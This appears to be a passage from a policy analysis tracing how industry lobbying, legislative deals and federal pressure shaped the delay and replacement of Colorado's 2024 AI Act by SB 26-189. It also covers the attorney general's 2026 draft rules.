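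Senator Mark Baisley then moved another amendment, L.014, which failed by three votes to four. The hearing summary records that he explained the amendment but not what it would have changed. Less than an hour after the hearing began, Rodriguez asked the committee to postpone his own bill indefinitely. The committee agreed by five votes to two, which killed the bill.

The Colorado Sun reported that CTA's opposition appeared to have changed Rodriguez's mind about going ahead with the bill. Rodriguez said that neither side was happy with it.

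### The failed attempts at a longer delay

Later that day, Polis and Weiser wrote to legislators asking them to "take action now" and delay the law until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed. In the passages The Colorado Sun quoted, they wrote that consumer advocates, businesses and other states needed more time to agree on a framework, and they did not mention the earlier promise. Rodriguez did not sign, so the three signers of the June 2024 letter were now publicly divided.

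The next night, 6 May, supporters of a delay tried to add it to SB 25-322, a bill about the attorney general's handling of consumer protection claims. Representative William Lindstedt said that school districts, universities and businesses had asked legislators to get the rules right. Titone offered 14 April 2026 instead, but that amendment failed, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). The bill had to pass a preliminary vote and a procedural report by midnight. A motion to cut off further amendments failed in the House, 30 to 34, and Titone talked until the deadline passed.

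Titone told colleagues that if companies kept getting more time, they would try to repeal the law. IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in the bill shortly before the debate, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025). CTA had requested the same delay the day before, but that does not establish that it helped arrange the attempt.

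After the session, Saunders said that CTA "remains focused on extending the implementation date" to at least 2027, according to *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado's AI law* (Richard, 2025). Kelly Kinnebrow, who had developed an AI platform and testified against the 2024 bill, viewed SB 25-318 more favourably and told Richard that its exemptions for start-ups were "important improvements". Therefore, not every small technology business shared CTA's opposition.

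### The August special session

Polis called legislators back on 21 August, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda. According to Andrews, Polis referred to the June 2024 agreement when he did so. In the passage Andrews quoted, Polis mentioned "widespread agreement that changes need to be made" and asked legislators to simplify the law and consider a delay.

Rodriguez no longer trusted the people asking for those changes. He said in Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025) that he was willing to compromise but thought his opponents wanted "to kill my policy". Some did, including JJ Ament of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, who said in Colorado Politics' *AI regulation, taxes* (2025) that the answer was "don't pass these bills". CTA publicly demanded a delay, not a repeal. Consumer and labour groups nevertheless accused "Big Tech and venture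 capital groups" of moving the goalposts and warned legislators that a delay would reward them for it.

Legislators introduced four competing bills, which the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025) summarised:

- SB 25B-004, sponsored by Rodriguez and Titone, would have replaced the 2024 law with a narrower set of disclosure duties.
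- HB 25B-1008 would have relied mainly on existing consumer protection and civil rights laws.
- HB 25B-1009 would have covered only employment and public safety decisions, and delayed the law to August 2027.
- SB 25B-008 would have repealed the 2024 law's consumer protections on the ground that existing law already prohibited discrimination.

The AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado supported Rodriguez's bill, while the Colorado Independent AI Coalition and Ibotta backed HB 25B-1008, according to The Colorado Sun. On the second day, the sponsors of HB 25B-1008 reduced it to a delay until October 2026. The two Republican bills, HB 25B-1009 and SB 25B-008, failed in their first committees.

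CTA wanted a delay to at least 2027, but its formal position on each bill is less clear. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national group with the same initials, asked Rodriguez for the same delay on 20 August, so it is easy to confuse the two groups' lobbying. The national group welcomed the removal of impact assessments from Rodriguez's bill but thought some of the bill's disclosure duties were technically infeasible, especially the duty to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision.

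Rodriguez's bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where he was not sure he had the votes. On 23 August he changed the committee's membership, giving Democrats a 5–2 majority instead of 4–3. By the next evening, legislators thought they had a deal. *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) reports that Rodriguez had dropped the list of 20 characteristics and offered a three-month delay.

The deal collapsed on Monday over joint and several liability, under which the state could have held either the developer or the deployer fully responsible for a violation. Simon reports that Rodriguez removed provisions that would have shielded companies in some circumstances, then withdrew the liability provision too late to save the agreement. The Colorado Chamber had already told its members to urge senators to vote no, according to Colorado Politics' *Tech group lauds move to delay new AI regulation*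 (2025). The Chamber objected that developers would become liable for discrimination caused by deployers.

Rodriguez blamed "big tech", and said that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together. But the Chamber opposed the deal, so business was not united behind it, at least by Monday. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that it and CTA had "worked in good faith to find a compromise", which indicates that CTA took part in the negotiations. Neither the Chamber's statement nor Saunders's shows that CTA made the decision that ended them.

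Rodriguez then replaced the text of SB 25B-004 with a delay to 30 June 2026. This was the latest date the bill could set, because the title of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) limited it to measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026". The House first voted for 1 October but then accepted the June date, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The final votes were 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Titone withdrew her sponsorship and urged colleagues to vote no. Polis signed the bill on 28 August, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025).

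### What industry gained

Saunders thanked Rodriguez for the delay and said it created an opportunity to work on "practical solutions". In September, CTA and the Colorado Chamber called the pause "not a setback" in a joint Colorado Politics article, *From pause to possibility* (2025). They said they wanted to build on existing progress rather than start over. The delay was at least six months shorter than CTA had wanted, and every duty in the 2024 law remained in place.

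An Axios Denver analysis of state records, quoted by Simon, found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's special-session bill. That count covers all sides and does not include total spending. Rodriguez later said technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money", but Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reported no figure from him. There is no comparable public estimate of what CTA spent on this law.

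Simon considered the outcome a poor return for industry, because the law survived intact and its sponsors had already offered a three-month delay. Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) describes it as a victory for the industry, which had won another session in which to weaken or repeal the law. Oduro's reading fits the bargaining better. By rejecting the August deal, industry had left the stricter 2024 law on the books, which made sense only if it expected a better offer in 2026. The new start date helped industry because it fell almost seven weeks after the next session's scheduled end, giving legislators the whole session to rewrite the law before anyone had to comply.

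## What the 2026 replacement law delivered

SB 26-189, which replaced the Colorado AI Act in May 2026, ended the reports to the attorney general, as promised in the June 2024 letter. It also removed the duty of care and impact assessments, which CTA had asked only to limit. But it kept the consumer's right to challenge a decision with the business that made it, and gave small companies no separate exemption.

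### The governor's working group

Polis appointed a new group on 13 October 2025 to negotiate a replacement. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025) reported 19 members plus two non-voting members. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) reported 18, drawn from AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups.

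Unlike the 2024 task force, this group included no legislators or lobbyists. It met in private with a professional facilitator, as Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber had suggested a year earlier. Furman was one of only five people on both bodies. Polis told the members that "Colorado should not go it alone" and asked them to study other states' laws, repeating the concern in the letter about a patchwork of rules.

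CTA took part in the group. According to Coltrain and Klamann's *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, other members included Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, and the investor Adam Burrows.

On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a framework. Nearly every member, including CTA, had voted yes with "targeted revisions", and those revisions could conflict, so the agreement was looser than a unanimous vote suggests. In KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), CTA president Brittany Morris Saunders said CTA hoped to see "this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation", but the article does not quote her on what CTA wanted to revise.

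The framework settled the dispute over liability that had ended the August 2025 talks. Courts would divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and a developer would not be liable if a deployer used its system in a way the developer had not intended. The framework would also give businesses 90 days to cure a violation, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

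Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced the resulting bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's amendments, again by 34 to 1, on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill two days later. Its co-sponsors included Titone, who had opposed the 2025 delay, and the Republican Mark Baisley.

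CTA's qualified vote in March is its clearest public position on the replacement. The vote does not show that CTA supported the final bill, which differed from the framework in ways that mattered to business, such as shortening the period for curing violations from 90 days to 60.

### The promises compared with the law

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) with the State of Colorado's 2024 letter and the December 2024 draft by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

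| Promise or request | Source | SB 26-189 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems | Letter | Covers fewer decisions but more kinds of software | Partly delivered |
| Focus on developers, not on smaller companies using bought software | Letter | Lighter duties for all deployers, with no exemption by size | Partly delivered |
| Replace proactive disclosure with investigation after the fact | Letter | No routine reports to the attorney general and no public summaries | Delivered |
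| Turn the consumer's appeal into a complaint to the attorney general | Letter and CTA | Deployers must offer human review where commercially reasonable | Not delivered |
| Consider other measures to help innovation, especially for early-stage companies | Letter | Nothing specifically for early-stage companies | Not delivered |
| Remain open to a delay | Letter | Starts on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date | Delivered |
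| Create a permanent 90-day right to cure | CTA | 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 | Partly delivered |
| Stop the attorney general's rules from adding to the law | CTA | Rules may "implement and clarify" the law | Partly delivered |
| End self-reporting of discrimination | CTA | No duty to self-report | Delivered |

**Definitions.** The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about an individual. Unlike the 2024 definition, this one does not require a system to infer how to generate its output, so a simple points formula could now qualify. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) therefore concludes that the new law covers a broader range of technology.

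The law's narrower scope comes from its other definitions. The list of covered decisions no longer includes legal services, and the law exempts fraud prevention, advertising and many routine tasks. An output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the 2024 test, an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the result. The law firm ZwillGen considers the new test "somewhat narrower" and notes that it does not automatically exclude decisions a person reviews.

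The 2026 law adopted only part of CTA's proposed exception for "preparatory" tools. It exempts a tool that summarises or organises applications for a recruiter, but not one that gives them scores that materially influence the choice.

**Small companies.** SB 26-189 freed all deployers from having to run risk programmes and complete impact assessments. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees would already have been exempt from those duties under the 2024 law, so they gained less than larger ones. Small deployers must still notify people, explain adverse decisions, arrange human reviews and keep records for three years. The law also reduced developers' documentation duties instead of shifting the work to them. Rating this promise "partly delivered" is therefore generous.

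A deployer must notify people before using a covered system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out which system it used and what types and sources of personal data went into it.

Unlike the 2024 law, the 2026 law does not require the deployer to give the main reasons for a decision, so a person could learn that a score counted against them without learning why it was low. People can still have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or the scores themselves.

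The 2024 law required an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The new law requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a weaker requirement that may help a business that receives thousands of requests. But it sets stronger standards for the reviewer, who must have training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the main evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. CTA's draft would have removed the appeal and, apparently, the rights to reasons and correction as well, so consumers kept much more than CTA had proposed.

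Under the 2026 law, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation, but only if he thinks it can be fixed. He can refuse if the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires in 2030, so it is closer to the temporary right in an early version of the 2024 bill than to the permanent one the Colorado Technology Association wanted.

The new law also drops the 2024 wording that tied a business's legal protection to "any additional requirements" in the rules. But it lets the attorney general write presumptions about when a system materially influences a decision, which gives the office considerable power over how widely the law applies.

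**Requests not in the table**

SB 26-189 went further than CTA's draft by abolishing the duty of care and impact assessments. Existing anti-discrimination law now governs discrimination by AI systems. Two other requests were less successful. The law protects trade secrets but not all "confidential or proprietary" information, and it gives lenders no general exemption. A lender can use its existing federal credit notice only if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

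Hospitals and insurers did better. The law exempts most health-care organisations from its main duties, except in employment decisions. It also treats insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. According to Coltrain and Klamann, these exemptions were among the issues that repeatedly delayed the working group's vote.

### One rejected job applicant

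Suppose a company with 60 employees buys software that scores job applications, and a recruiter rejects an applicant partly because of her low score.

The 2024 law would have required the company, which was too large for the small-business exemption, to run a risk programme, assess the system's impact every year and publish a summary of the systems it used. The company would have had to notify the applicant in advance, then give her the main reasons for the rejection, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. If it had discovered that the software discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

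The letter suggested much lighter duties for a company like this, which uses someone else's software in the ordinary course of business. But it did not define "smaller companies", so the company could not have been sure it qualified. The applicant could have complained to the attorney general or the Colorado Civil Rights Commission, but would have lost her right to appeal to the employer.

CTA's draft would still have required the company to have a risk programme, a yearly assessment and a public summary, unless the scoring counted as an exempt preparatory task. After rejecting the applicant, the company would have had to tell her which AI system it had used and that she could report concerns to the attorney general. It would not have had to give her reasons, a correction or an appeal, and it would have had 90 days to fix any violation.

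SB 26-189 requires no programme, assessment or public summary. The company can post a notice beside its application form. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it must tell her what part the software played and how to use her rights. If the software recorded the wrong qualification, she can have the error corrected and ask for a person to reconsider her application where commercially reasonable.

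If someone wins a claim under existing anti-discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the company that used the software and the software's developer. If the company used the software as intended, the developer cannot rely on a contract that makes the company pay for the developer's own discrimination.

The new law requires less work from this company before anyone applies than either the 2024 law or CTA's draft. It is better for the applicant than CTA's draft but worse than the 2024 law, mainly because she has no right to be told the reasons.

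### The lawsuit and federal pressure

Colorado also came under federal pressure while it was rewriting the law. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order criticising state laws on algorithmic discrimination. The order singled out Colorado and indicated that its law required companies to alter truthful AI outputs, although Government Technology points out that no Colorado law contains such language.

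In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block SB 24-205 on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened on 24 April. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement. According to Arnold & Porter, the stay was based on the likelihood that the working group's bill would replace the law, not on the merits of xAI's case.

Bargaining within Colorado explains the content of SB 26-189 better than federal pressure does. Polis appointed the working group before Trump issued his order, and the group published its framework before xAI sued. The largest cuts had been proposed even earlier. Rodriguez offered to remove the duty of care in April 2025, and his August 2025 bill did not require impact assessments.

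Federal pressure may have made a deal more urgent and helped produce the lopsided votes, but the 30 June start date already gave both sides a strong reason to settle. The Sum & Substance also reported that people blamed the 2024 law for the data company Palantir's move from Denver to Miami, but it gave no evidence that the law caused the move.

The new law was lighter, but it still drew federal objections. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement saying that the law "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law might override it. The FTC argued that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' output. Those provisions mostly apply Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws.

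### Refinement or retreat

Consumer advocates in the working group did not call the framework a defeat. Molina called it "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". Robinson was more guarded, saying the process for turning it into law was "clear as mud". Titone thought the framework would be a meaningful step only if the bill stayed close to it.

The 2026 law dropped several protections that consumer groups had wanted to keep. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the central change is that notices to consumers replace duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general. As a result, the new law does not require any business to look for discrimination in its systems. A rejected applicant sees only her own case, which seldom reveals that a system treats a whole group unfairly.

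Others see the law as a refinement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it "far from a deregulatory measure", because it gives people rights against a wider range of businesses and activities. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law shifts attention from the technology to its effects on people. The law also kept what Rodriguez had told KUNC were his "core values": that people know about the decision and can correct mistakes.

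The case for refinement is convincing on transparency but not on prevention. Even on transparency, the bill's supporters overstated what it does. The Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* says people deserve to know "what criteria went into that decision". The statute guarantees them a description of the system's role and, on request, the types and sources of data, but this information might not reveal the criteria.

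### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft went well beyond the statute, setting out what employers must tell rejected applicants, who may review a decision and what records to keep. The office also asked the public to choose between two tests for "materially influence".

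The office issued a revised draft on 6 October. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the draft's test but objected to the accompanying presumption that a system had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. The business could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

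Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter might reach the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons. That is true, but the employer has the evidence. Without a presumption, employers could decide that their tools had no influence, which is what researchers thought had happened under New York City's hiring law. In the example above, the presumption would apply to the 60-person company once its recruiter read the low score and rejected the applicant.

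The U.S. Chamber also raised practical objections to the revised draft, which would require deployers to name each source of personal data, including specific data brokers and former employers. A deployer that did not hold the relevant data would have 15 days to give the consumer a list of everyone who did. People could also ask to see the score a system had given them, which the Chamber said might expose how the system worked. The Chamber complained that several rules "go beyond the statutory text," an objection similar to the one CTA and its partners had made to the attorney general's powers in December 2024.

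Both sides repeated their arguments at the public hearing on 26 October. Technology, banking and other business groups complained that the rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged start dates. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

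Weiser's office has kept the January start date but said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". That may change, because Weiser's term ends within days of the law taking effect and his successor can set different priorities.

On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on 1 January, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. The two states' thresholds differ greatly, so the consistent state rules hoped for in the letter have not been achieved. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that the xAI case was still running in October and that enforcement remained suspended. However, xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and it is unclear whether the suspension would stop the state from enforcing the new one.
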